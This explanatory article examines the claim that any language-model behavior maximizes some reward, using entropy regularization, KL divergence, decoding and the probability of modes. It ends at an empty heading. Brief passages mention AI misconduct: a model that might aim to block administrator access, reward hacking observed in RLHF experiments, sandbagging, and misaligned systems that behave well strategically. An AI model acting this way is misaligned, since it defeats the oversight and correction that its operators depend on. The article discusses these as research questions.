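# The objection that any behavior maximizes some reward, applied to language models

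## What does the objection say, and what terms does it use?

Economists, decision theorists and machine-learning researchers often explain behavior by naming a quantity that the behavior maximizes, such as profit for a firm or the chance of winning for a chess program. The objection is that such explanations can be too easy to produce. Whatever a system does, someone can afterwards write down a reward that the system maximizes by doing exactly that. The bare statement that the system maximizes a reward is therefore vacuous, because it fits every possible behavior.

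Much of the recent argument concerns language models, which give a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. The LessWrong forum thread *Does a LLM have a utility function?* shows how the argument usually starts. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the preferred option has the higher expected number. One commenter answered yes, saying that the model wants the best next token, meaning the most likely one. Someone replied that this was the training signal, not a utility function. Another commenter pointed out that a deployed model's parameters no longer change, so its score on the training objective can no longer affect what it does. The thread also includes a suggestion to ask whether a utility function is a useful abstraction, one that shortens the description of the model's decisions.

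Most of those replies dispute whether the statement is true. The objection is that it is true but uninteresting, because a rock or a robot that twitches at random also maximizes some reward.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) presents a scholarly version of the rock example. It starts from MacDermott and colleagues' definition, on which a system is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behavior well by assuming it optimizes that function. The usual example is a mouse in a grid with a piece of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone. Because the stone cannot move, it cannot get closer to the cheese, so whatever it does counts as optimal. The same is true of a mouse in a grid without cheese, or one whose every path ends in a black hole. They also discuss a language model that may or may not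 have the goal of blocking administrator access to the server it runs on. The stone is a weaker example than it looks, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede, because MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system is never goal-directed toward a utility function it cannot affect. The black hole example is harder to dismiss, because whether that result rules it out depends on what "affect" means.

Some sceptics have a different complaint, which is that utility functions describe language models badly. In *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, Nottingham reports having spent a year trying to extract utility functions from language models. Nottingham came to doubt that AI models can usefully be modeled as maximizing such functions, largely because many of the apparent preferences flip when the conditions change. But if any behavior maximizes some utility function,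 then some function also fits these flips. Nottingham must have had a narrower description in mind, presumably one utility function that holds across wordings and contexts, and the objection does not apply to that.

### From next tokens to a policy

Suppose a toy model can complete the prompt "Tomorrow will be" in only three ways: A, "mostly dry", with probability 0.5; B, "mostly wet", with probability 0.3; and C, "cold", with probability 0.2.

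The model arrives at these numbers one token at a time. It gives the first token "mostly" a probability of 0.8 and "cold" 0.2. After "mostly" it gives "dry" 0.625 and "wet" 0.375, and each completion then ends. The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities along the way, so A gets 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and B gets 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) states the general rule for a prompt x and a response y:

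π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here π is the model, and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the response's tokens in order. A real model assigns probabilities over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Its last step, the softmax, exponentiates each token's score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a nonzero probability, and one version of the objection relies on this.

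Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in documents such as books, news articles and code. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call this phase pre-training and its product a base model. The training objective is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens that actually came next, and training increases this sum. Developers then usually fine-tune the base model on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make the responses they prefer more probable. The fine-tuned model still gives probabilities to texts. For instance, fine-tuning might change the toy model's probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

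The term "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for its actions. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Adding the chosen token to the text produces the next situation. One can also treat the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action, in which case the toy model has three possible actions.

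Any language model is a policy in this sense, whatever goes on inside it, though the word can suggest more. In the discussion of *How would a language model become goal directed*, one participant listed several ways in which a model might come to pursue goals, and a reader protested that this implied a jump "from outputting text to having behavior". If we call the model a policy, outputting text counts as behavior by definition. The formulas look the same whether one wants the language model to be a decision-maker acting in a world or a model of a probability distribution over texts, and a commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* thought the remaining difference was mostly philosophical.

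### Reward, entropy and KL divergence

A reward is a number given to each response or token. The expected reward of a policy is the average of those numbers, weighted by how often the policy produces each response. A policy maximizes a reward if no other policy has a higher expected reward. Suppose a grader gives B a reward of 1 and gives A and C a reward of 0. The toy model then has an expected reward of 0.3, while a policy that always answers B has an expected reward of 1, so the toy model does not maximize this reward. The claim that a model maximizes a reward can therefore be false if the reward is fixed in advance. The objection applies when the speaker can choose the reward after seeing the behavior.

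Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, defines it for a language model as the average of minus the log-probability of what the model samples:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the toy model, minus the log-probability is 0.693 for A, 1.204 for B and 1.609 for C, so the entropy is

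0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 ≈ 1.03 nats.

A model that always answered A would have an entropy of zero, and one that gave each of the three completions a probability of one third would have the maximum, 1.10 nats.

Entropy regularization adds a bonus to the expected reward, equal to a weight λ times the policy's entropy. The weight λ is the regularization temperature, and it has nothing to do with the temperature setting that users adjust when they sample text. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes the bonus as a tie-breaker: it favors policies that spread their choices over actions of similar value, and it leaves exactly one optimal policy where plain reward might leave many. It can also reverse a ranking. Take the grader who rewards only B, and set λ to 1. The toy model now scores 0.3 + 1.03 = 1.33, and the policy that always answers B scores 1 + 0 = 1. (Neither is the best possible.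 The best policy answers B about 58 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly.)

The last quantity compares two distributions. The KL divergence of q from p is the average, under q, of log q minus log p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If p is the toy model and q the fine-tuned version with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.20 nats. Swapping the two gives about 0.23 nats, so the order matters. Developers who fine-tune with reinforcement learning often subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward, which discourages large changes from the original model. Li and colleagues mention a second purpose, which is to limit reward hacking, where a model finds adversarial ways to get a high score.

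### Three claims behind one slogan

"Any behavior maximizes some reward" runs together three claims that differ in what they say and in when they hold.

The most literal reading is that every deterministic policy maximizes some reward. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, like a model that answers A every time. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), a paper on working out rewards from observed behavior, constructs such a reward by assigning a positive value to the action the policy takes and zero to all others. It also mentions that every policy is optimal under a constant reward. This reading leaves out randomness. Plain reward maximization always has at least one deterministic optimum, so the toy model can be optimal only if A, B and C all earn the same reward. Any other split among the three is then just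 as good, so no plain reward makes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 the only optimal split.

Accounting for a policy's exact probabilities requires the claim that every random policy maximizes some reward plus an entropy bonus. Cao and colleagues prove this for policies that give every action some probability, as language models do because of the softmax. For the toy model with λ = 1, a suitable reward is the log-probability reward, which is the logarithm of the model's own probabilities: −0.69 for A, −1.20 for B and −1.61 for C. The toy model is the only policy that maximizes this reward plus the bonus. If the twitching robot picks among its movements with equal probability, its policy is the only one that maximizes a constant reward plus the bonus.

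The slogan's third meaning is that every set of choices fits some utility function. This concerns comparisons between outcomes, while the other two meanings concern how often a policy takes each action. As stated, the claim is false. The LessWrong thread gives the counterexample of a traveler who prefers New York to Kansas, Kansas to Nigeria and Nigeria to New York, and so flies in circles forever. No assignment of one number to each place can fit those preferences, because each number would have to be larger than itself. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes representation theorems, in which behavior satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective rationalizes it, so no objective rationalizes behavior that violates the axioms. The claim becomes true only if the speaker may also choose what counts as an outcome. For instance, the speaker could assign a utility of one to every history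 in which the system does what it actually does and zero to all others, in which case even the traveler maximizes utility.

So when someone says "that's true of everything," it helps to ask which of these they mean. Every language model is optimal for its own log-probability, but its choices between, say, two policy proposals could easily fail to fit one ranking.

### Why people argue over it

Researchers who worry that AI systems may pursue their own goals have reason to talk about preferences. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model cannot strategically pursue misaligned goals, for example by deliberately underperforming on a test (sandbagging), unless its preferences influence what it does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that good behavior becomes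 weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with misaligned objectives may behave well for as long as that serves them. Both warnings would mean little if it were vacuous to say that a model has preferences.

Some of the evidence goes beyond the bare claim that any behavior maximizes some reward. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that language models consistently pick the outcome they rate highest in open-ended decisions, and takes this as a sign that they actively use utility functions that emerged in training. A model could fail to pick what it rates highest, so this result was not guaranteed. The paper also reports that larger models increasingly treat certain states as means to later rewards, and that models would trade two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania. Whether this pattern amounts to having goals is a further question, which the reply about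 rocks does not answer.

People also use the same vocabulary to reassure, arguing that if a language model maximizes only the accuracy of its next-token predictions, it has no other goals. Marks and colleagues describe the two extremes of this dispute. In what they call the shoggoth view, named after a fictional alien creature, the model itself has agency and only plays the helpful assistant. In the operating-system view, the model is a prediction engine with no agency of its own, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. They add that agency has no well-established definition, and they leave open which view is right.

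The log-probability reward cannot settle that dispute, because the toy model has such a reward on either view. An engine with no agency would be optimal for it, and so would a schemer that produced the same probabilities in every situation. It is therefore a mistake to infer that a model is dangerous because it maximizes a reward, or that it is safe because the reward is only about predicting text.

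In *What Do LLMs Want?*, the economists Cook, Modig and colleagues ask what hidden preferences shape the outputs of language models, but they state early on that the models "don't actually want anything". They set out to measure behavioral tendencies that resemble preferences. Developers instill some of these on purpose, such as caution and politeness, while others come unintentionally from the training text.

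## Why is every language model optimal for the reward equal to its own log-probability?

Answering A every time maximizes the log-probability reward alone, because A is the toy model's most probable completion. Giving each completion a probability of one third maximizes the entropy bonus alone. When the bonus has a weight of one, the sum of the two is highest at probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are the model's own. A short proof extends this result to every language model.

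Let p be the model and let q be any policy that responds to the same prompt. The score of q is its expected reward plus its entropy:

J(q) = Σ q(y) log p(y) − Σ q(y) log q(y)

Both sums are averages under q, so they combine into one:

J(q) = Σ q(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ) = −KL(q‖p)

It remains to show that the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q and p are equal. This is Gibbs' inequality. It follows from the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Set t = p(y)/q(y) for each response that q can produce, multiply by q(y), and add up over those responses:

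J(q) ≤ Σ q(y) ( p(y)/q(y) − 1 ) = Σ p(y) − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because p's probabilities for any set of responses add up to at most one. J(q) is zero only if p(y)/q(y) equals one for every response y that q can produce. Since q's probabilities for those responses add up to one, p's do too, and p gives every other response zero probability. Then q equals p, so p is the only policy that scores zero.

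Here are the scores of four policies when the reward is the toy model's log-probability:

| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toy model (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | −1.03 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −1.17 | 1.10 | −0.07 |
| Fine-tuned version (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | −0.84 | 0.64 | −0.20 |
| Always A (1, 0, 0) | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The policy that always answers A earns the most reward but still comes last. The proof doesn't depend on any facts about text, training or neural networks, so a loaded die is optimal in the same sense for a reward equal to the log-probability of each face.

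### Other weights on the entropy bonus

For a general reward r and a general weight λ, the score is the expected reward plus λ times the entropy. Let Z be the sum of exp(r(y)/λ) over all responses, and let p*(y) = exp(r(y)/λ) / Z. Then r(y) = λ log p*(y) + λ log Z, and substituting this into the score gives

E_q[r] + λH(q) = λ log Z − λ KL(q‖p*)

Only the second term depends on q, so p* is the unique optimum. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues call this the Gibbs variational principle in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

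If the reward is log p, the optimal policy is proportional to p^(1/λ), which in general equals p only when λ is one. For p to be optimal at another value of λ, the reward must be λ log p plus a constant. The constant can differ between prompts because it adds the same amount to every policy's score on a given prompt. The table shows both calculations for the toy model, with rounded figures.

| λ | Best policy for the reward log p (A, B, C) | Reward that makes the toy model optimal (A, B, C) |
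|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | −1.39, −2.41, −3.22 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.69, −1.20, −1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | −0.35, −0.60, −0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.994, 0.006, 0.0001 | −0.07, −0.12, −0.16 |

A weight above one flattens the distribution and a weight below one sharpens it, until at zero only the most probable completion is left. The right-hand column shows that setting the weight to one only fixes the units of reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that we can always multiply the temperature into the reward, so an explicit temperature adds no generality. Doubling both λ and the rewards leaves the toy model's best policy unchanged, so its output can't show whether λ is one.

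### What exactly is vacuous

Given an entropy bonus of positive weight, every language model that gives each response a nonzero probability is the unique optimum for some reward, which the proof constructs. Saying that such a reward exists for a particular model is therefore vacuous, since it is equally true of a model that insults its users and a helpful one.

Saying that a model is optimal for a particular reward does rule out other models. The claim that a model is optimal for rewards of −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61 at λ = 1 is true of the toy model and false of its fine-tuned version, because it holds exactly when the model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But these rewards are just the logarithms of the probabilities, so they carry the same information. Someone who knows the rewards for "Tomorrow will be" learns nothing about how the model completes "Yesterday was", because the rewards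 for that prompt are the logarithms of a different set of probabilities. Cao and colleagues explain that people who infer rewards from behavior often need more than a reward that fits, because only the specific reward an agent faces supports predictions about what the agent will do in a changed environment.

Probabilities of exactly zero need separate treatment. The softmax never produces one, but the software around a model can, for instance by sampling only from the ten most probable tokens. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and the result still holds if we accept that as a reward. A policy that sometimes gives a response with probability zero under the model scores minus infinity, which is why Belomestny and colleagues set the KL divergence to infinity in this case. A policy that never gives that response receives no penalty, since zero times minus infinity counts as zero by convention.

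If rewards must be finite, the result fails for systems that never give certain responses. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so the best policy gives every response a positive probability. With finite rewards, the claim therefore rules out some behavior, though not much. Suppose the toy model had a fourth completion with a reward of −20. At λ = 1, the best policy would choose it about twice in a billion samples, which in practice nobody could distinguish from never choosing it.

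### Where the identity comes from

The mathematics is older than language models. Researchers developed it to compute good actions and to work out people's goals from their behavior. Levine's tutorial traces the link between control and statistical inference to Rudolf Kalman, who described in 1960 how a method for estimating the state of a system could also solve a class of control problems.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modeled the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh by assuming that the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Their location data came from 25 drivers over 12 weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles. The reward was a weighted sum of only 22 counts, such as miles of each type of road and numbers of left turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and tested the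 model on the rest. The model's most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 percent for a model that predicts the fastest route. The reward had empirical content because the 22 weights might well have failed to predict the other trips. If they had instead set the reward of each observed route to the logarithm of its observed frequency, the model would have fit those routes perfectly but could not have predicted routes to a new destination.

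Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, reached the same mathematics from engineering. His controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and incurs a penalty equal to their KL divergence from the system's passive dynamics, which is how the system behaves when left alone. In his example, a coin that is fair when left alone carries a penalty of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best controller biases the coin so that heads comes up 27 percent of the time. It could rule out heads altogether, but that would increase the divergence penalty by more than it reduced the penalty for heads. Todorov also forbids transitions that have zero probability under the passive dynamics, which keeps the divergence finite and rules out physically impossible moves.

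In Todorov's setup, if the language model is the passive dynamics and every response has the same cost, the best controller leaves the model unchanged and its control cost is zero. On this reading, saying that a model is optimal for its own log-probability means only that the model follows its own distribution.

Levine derives the formula by labeling each action "optimal" with probability equal to the exponential of its reward, then conditioning on that label. With log-probability rewards, that probability is 0.5 for completion A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. If we propose the three completions equally often and keep only those labeled optimal, the ones we keep follow the toy model's distribution.

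Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018), in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, applied the framework to text, where each chosen symbol fully determines the next state. They proved that the best entropy-regularized policy, choosing one symbol at a time, reproduces a target distribution over whole sequences in which each sequence's probability is proportional to its exponentiated reward. They also capped the length of the text, so the number of possible responses is finite.

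Levine shows that when the environment's next state is random, plain conditioning produces a policy that acts as if it could influence the random outcomes, and so takes excessive risks. He corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities constant. A single response involves no such randomness, but a conversation does, because the model doesn't control the user's replies.

The result holds only if the entropy bonus covers the whole response. Levine distinguishes this full maximum-entropy objective from a common shortcut, which rewards randomness at each step the system reaches but doesn't reward reaching steps where more randomness is possible. In the toy model, starting with "mostly" leaves a further choice between "dry" and "wet", while starting with "cold" leaves none. The full objective includes the entropy of that later choice in the value of "mostly" and so recovers its probability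 of 0.8. With the same log-probability reward, the shortcut lowers the probability of "mostly" to about 0.67 and raises that of "cold" from 0.2 to 0.33.

### What justifies the entropy term?

The result depends on the entropy bonus, so anyone who describes a language model this way needs a reason to include the bonus. Pre-training does not provide that reason, because its objective contains no bonus for the entropy of the model's own output.

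Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, examine three reasons that researchers give for using the bonus in reinforcement learning, and they find problems with each:

- The bonus encourages exploration. But ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce random policies, and many papers that train with the bonus then evaluate a deterministic version of the result.
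- It connects control to probabilistic inference. But maximizing the likelihood directly leads to risk-seeking.
- It makes optimization smoother. But this does not explain why solving the wrong problem smoothly should solve the right one.

They add that the axioms of utility theory can motivate ordinary reinforcement learning, while the maximum-entropy version "has no such fundamental motivation". Even if the three reasons were sound, they would support training a system in a certain way but would not show that the finished model has entropy among its aims.

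Eysenbach and Levine answer that the bonus suits problems in which the reward is uncertain. In one of these, someone hides a target and a player guesses until the guess is right, drawing each guess from the same distribution. Suppose the target is A, B or C with the toy model's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A player who always guesses A may never finish. A player who guesses with the toy model's probabilities needs three guesses on average, and so does one who guesses uniformly. The best player guesses in proportion to the square roots of those probabilities, which gives 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 and an average of 2.90 guesses. This is the λ = 2 row of the table above, so a problem can have an entropy-regularized solution even when entropy is not part of its definition.

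However, the example depends on the player having no memory. A player who remembers wrong guesses can try A, then B, then C, and needs only 1.7 guesses on average. The example also has the original difficulty when used to justify the ascribed reward, because the toy model is itself the best memoryless player for a target with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and every model that gives each response some probability is the best such player for some target. Eysenbach and Levine similarly concede that maximum-entropy methods minimize regret in *some* problem of this kind, without specifying how one would obtain the reward.

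Maximizing reward plus entropy is also provably equivalent to playing against an adversary who chooses the reward. Gibbs' inequality proves the one-step case. Let the adversary pick any distribution u and add −log u(y) to the reward for each response y. The least this can add to a policy's average reward is the policy's entropy, which happens when u equals the policy. A policy that always answers A therefore gains nothing, because the adversary puts all of u on A. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves a related guarantee, that a policy trained with an entropy bonus on one reward also does well on other rewards that are not too much smaller. That is a good reason to add the bonus when a designer has a reward but does not fully trust it, but nobody specified a reward for a base model's responses.

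The entropy bonus is not a dependable safeguard in practice either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports experiments with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to write summaries that a learned reward model scores highly. At the higher learning rate, all three exploited flaws in the reward model whatever the weight on entropy. At a lower rate, the smallest model improved, but it did about as well without the bonus. A model can also increase its bonus by writing longer responses, so the experiments divided the bonus by length. Length gives no such advantage under the log-probability reward, because longer responses also have lower log-probabilities. For the model whose log-probabilities define the reward, the lower reward exactly cancels the larger bonus.

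The best-developed justification for the entropy term is that it reflects what the observer does not know, and that it implies nothing about whether the taxi drivers like variety. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that when we know only certain averages, we should choose the distribution with the highest entropy that matches them, since any other choice assumes more than we know. Ziebart and colleagues used this rule for the drivers because many distributions over routes fitted the same road counts. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) proved that an extended version of the rule minimizes the worst-case loss of someone predicting the next action.

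That justification hardly applies when someone can read a language model's probabilities directly. The rule chooses among distributions that fit incomplete information, but here the information is complete, and only the toy model's own distribution matches all of its probabilities.

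## What does the same reward call for when the entropy term is removed?

Without the entropy bonus, the log-probability reward calls for the most probable text every time. This follows from the form of the expected reward:

E_q[r] = Σ q(y) r(y)

The formula multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds up the results, so it is linear in the policy q. Moving a small probability ε from response y to response y′ changes the total by ε × (r(y′) − r(y)), regardless of how the policy distributes the rest. In the toy model, moving 0.1 from C to A raises the expected log-probability by 0.1 × (1.61 − 0.69) ≈ 0.09, and moving another 0.1 raises it by the same amount. With the bonus, the first move would also have reduced entropy by 0.13 nats, so the total would have fallen. Without the bonus, moving probability to texts with higher reward keeps raising the total until all the probability is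 on the texts with the highest reward. For the reward log p, that is the mode, or several modes if they tie.

The toy model, at −1.03, therefore loses to always answering A, at −0.69, and is no longer optimal for its own log-probability.

Under plain maximization, the optimal choice also does not vary smoothly with the reward, as Cao and colleagues point out. If B's reward rose from −1.20 to −0.70, the best policy would still never answer B, but at −0.68 it would always answer B.

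### Only a constant reward fits

No other plain reward makes the toy model the only optimal one either. The toy model is optimal only when A, B and C all get the same reward, and then every other distribution over them is optimal too. If one text got a higher reward than another, moving probability from the worse text to the better one would raise the expected reward, and this is always possible because the toy model gives every text some probability.

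By the same argument, any model that gives every text some probability maximizes plain expected reward only if the reward is constant for each prompt, and then every other model is equally optimal. The claim that a model maximizes some reward is emptier without the entropy bonus than with it, because the fitted reward contains no information about the model's probabilities. The log-probability reward is constant only for a model that gives all texts the same probability, and such a model would output random strings.

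A deterministic policy, however, is the unique optimum of a reward given only for the actions it takes. A language model becomes deterministic under greedy decoding, where the software around it always picks the most probable next token. Users usually get this by setting the sampling temperature to zero. If the software samples from all tokens instead, the only plain reward that makes the same network optimal is a constant one. If it samples from only the ten most probable tokens, a reward of 1 for every text the system can produce and 0 for the rest makes it optimal, along with any other way of dividing probability among those texts. What the network has learned is the same at every setting, which is a good reason not to infer a goal from the reward that fits.

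### Greedy decoding can miss the mode

One commenter in the LessWrong thread said that a language model wants the most likely next token. But always taking that token doesn't necessarily produce the most likely text. It does in the toy model, where "mostly" and then "dry" leads to A. A second model might complete "The forecast is" with "mostly" with a probability of 0.6 and "heavy" with a probability of 0.4. It follows "mostly" with "dry", "wet" or "grey" equally often, so each of these texts has a probability of 0.2. It follows "heavy" with "rain" nine times in ten, so "heavy rain" has a probability of 0.36. A system that always takes the most likely token would start with "mostly" and so could not produce "heavy rain", the most likely text.

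Greedy decoding starts with "mostly" and ends with a text of probability 0.2, which scores −1.61 on the log-probability reward. The mode, "heavy rain", scores −1.02. Sampling from the model scores −1.46 on average, so here greedy decoding does worse than sampling on the reward it seems to maximize. Beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts in parallel, would find "heavy rain" with a width of two.

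Lowering the sampling temperature has the same limitation. It sharpens each next-token distribution separately, whereas reducing the entropy weight λ, as the previous section showed, gives a policy proportional to p^(1/λ), which sharpens the distribution over whole texts. The table compares the two for the forecast model, with λ and the sampling temperature both at 0.5, so both methods square probabilities.

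| Text | Model | Sampling temperature 0.5 | Whole texts sharpened, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly dry / wet / grey (each) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| heavy rain | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| heavy snow | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

The lower temperature makes the mode *less* probable. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, explain this as the difference between a sum of powers and a power of a sum. Whole-text sharpening squares the probability of each text and then adds up those that begin with "mostly", which gives 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. Token-by-token sharpening adds first and then squares, which gives 0.6² = 0.36. The corresponding weights for "heavy" are 0.13 and 0.16, so only whole-text sharpening favors "heavy" as the first token.

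According to *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), whole-text sharpening favors tokens whose continuations are more peaked, so matching it requires information about what comes later. Getting that information takes a lot of computation. Karan and Du's method writes a stretch of text, rewrites it from a random point, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the two versions' probabilities. They estimate that this generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

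### What the modes of real models look like

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found exact modes for neural translation systems. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 words than there are atoms in the observable universe, so their program could not check them all. But because a text's probability can only fall as it gets longer, the program could abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability dropped below that of the best complete one found so far.

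In a test on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8 percent of them. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. Beam search of width ten scored 30.3, and greedy decoding scored 29.3. Beam search did well because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7 percent of the sentences. With a larger and better model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8 percent.

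If we fix the reward as log p and leave out the entropy bonus, the claim that a system maximizes its reward can be false. For the beam-search system, it was false on more than half of the sentences.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied open-ended writing by having GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model, generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web document. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average minus log-probability per token (a perplexity of 12 corresponds to a choice among 12 equally likely tokens). They also counted how often a passage ended in a loop, with the same phrase appearing at least three times in a row.

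| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the model | 22.73 | 0.22% |

The high-probability text is far more predictable than human writing. Loops also reinforce themselves, because the model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Wider beams produced fewer loops, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute this largely to shorter output. On one prompt, about a herd of unicorns, a beam width of 64 or more made the model stop immediately. Beam search is approximate, so any of this text may not be the mode.

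### Why would the most probable text be bad?

Part of the answer is not specific to language. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example of a random sequence of ones and zeros in which ones have a probability of 0.8. The most probable sequence is all ones, but with 100 draws its probability is about one in five billion, and a typical sequence has about 80 ones. The shortfall from the previous subsections also grows with length. With 100 draws, the log-probability reward is about −22 for the all-ones sequence and averages about −50 for the random process.

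That explains why sampling almost never produces the most probable long text, but that text could still be good. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a 2024 survey, reports one explanation for why it often isn't. The most probable text has so little probability that small errors in the model's estimates can determine which text ranks first.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a model without any errors could have a bad mode too. Suppose there are 2^100 equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. The probability is split among so many good abstracts that each gets almost none, so a bad text becomes the mode unless the fraction of bad examples is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Sampling is hardly affected, because a perfect model produces bad texts only as often as they occur in the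 data. If there were only 20 good answers, the fraction could be as high as one third before a bad text became the mode.

One of their translations shows the mechanism in a real model. Given a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the model's most probable output is empty, with a log-probability of −7.91, or about one chance in 2,700. Its most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people," has a log-probability of −9.60, or about one in 15,000. The empty output is a single sequence, while the probability of a good translation is divided among many possible wordings. When Yoshida and colleagues required a particular length of up to 12 tokens, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent if the length left room for a sentence, so the model was not rating gibberish above good translations of the same length.

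Their account also fits a pattern that simple errors would not obviously produce. As source sentences get longer, the empty translation becomes less probable but is more often the mode, because the probability of any single good translation falls faster.

Holtzman and colleagues instead conjectured that human text seldom stays highly predictable for long because people avoid stating the obvious. They doubted that larger models trained on the same next-word objective would solve the problem.

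### Larger and tuned models

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions as prompts. The mode of the base model, LLaMA, was empty for 70.7 percent of them. For two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the rate fell to 16 percent (Alpaca) and 7.7 percent (Guanaco), as one would expect, since their training examples always contained a full response. But Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 prompts, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly for factual questions with a single answer, where the probability is split among few good texts.

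They could not search the largest public models of the time. The newer evidence comes from greedy decoding and narrow beams, which can miss the mode, as the forecast model shows, but it does indicate whether high-probability text still goes wrong. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open models trained to reason at length, and counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76 percent of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family in 37 percent. QwQ-32B looped in only 4 percent, so size was not the only factor. A small model trained on QwQ-32B's outputs looped in 30 percent. A perfect copy would loop as often as its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the looping to errors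 in learning. That seems right for these loops, although empty modes can occur without such errors.

They also found several instruction-tuned models that rarely looped. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that proprietary models looped less than open ones, but most proprietary models still had a loop rate above 15 percent on numerical tasks from a benchmark built to study looping. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude Opus 4.1 series were exceptions. Raising the temperature made loops rarer but didn't eliminate them.

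Searching for more probable text still helps in some tasks. *Beyond Decoder-only*, a 2025 study of translation with large language models, found that beam search of width five consistently gave better translations than sampling. This fits Yoshida and colleagues' argument, since a source sentence narrows the range of good answers. But on questions about checking reasoning, *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) found that beam search guided by the model's own perplexity gave no benefit at any width with three 7-billion-parameter models.

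### A small entropy weight instead of none

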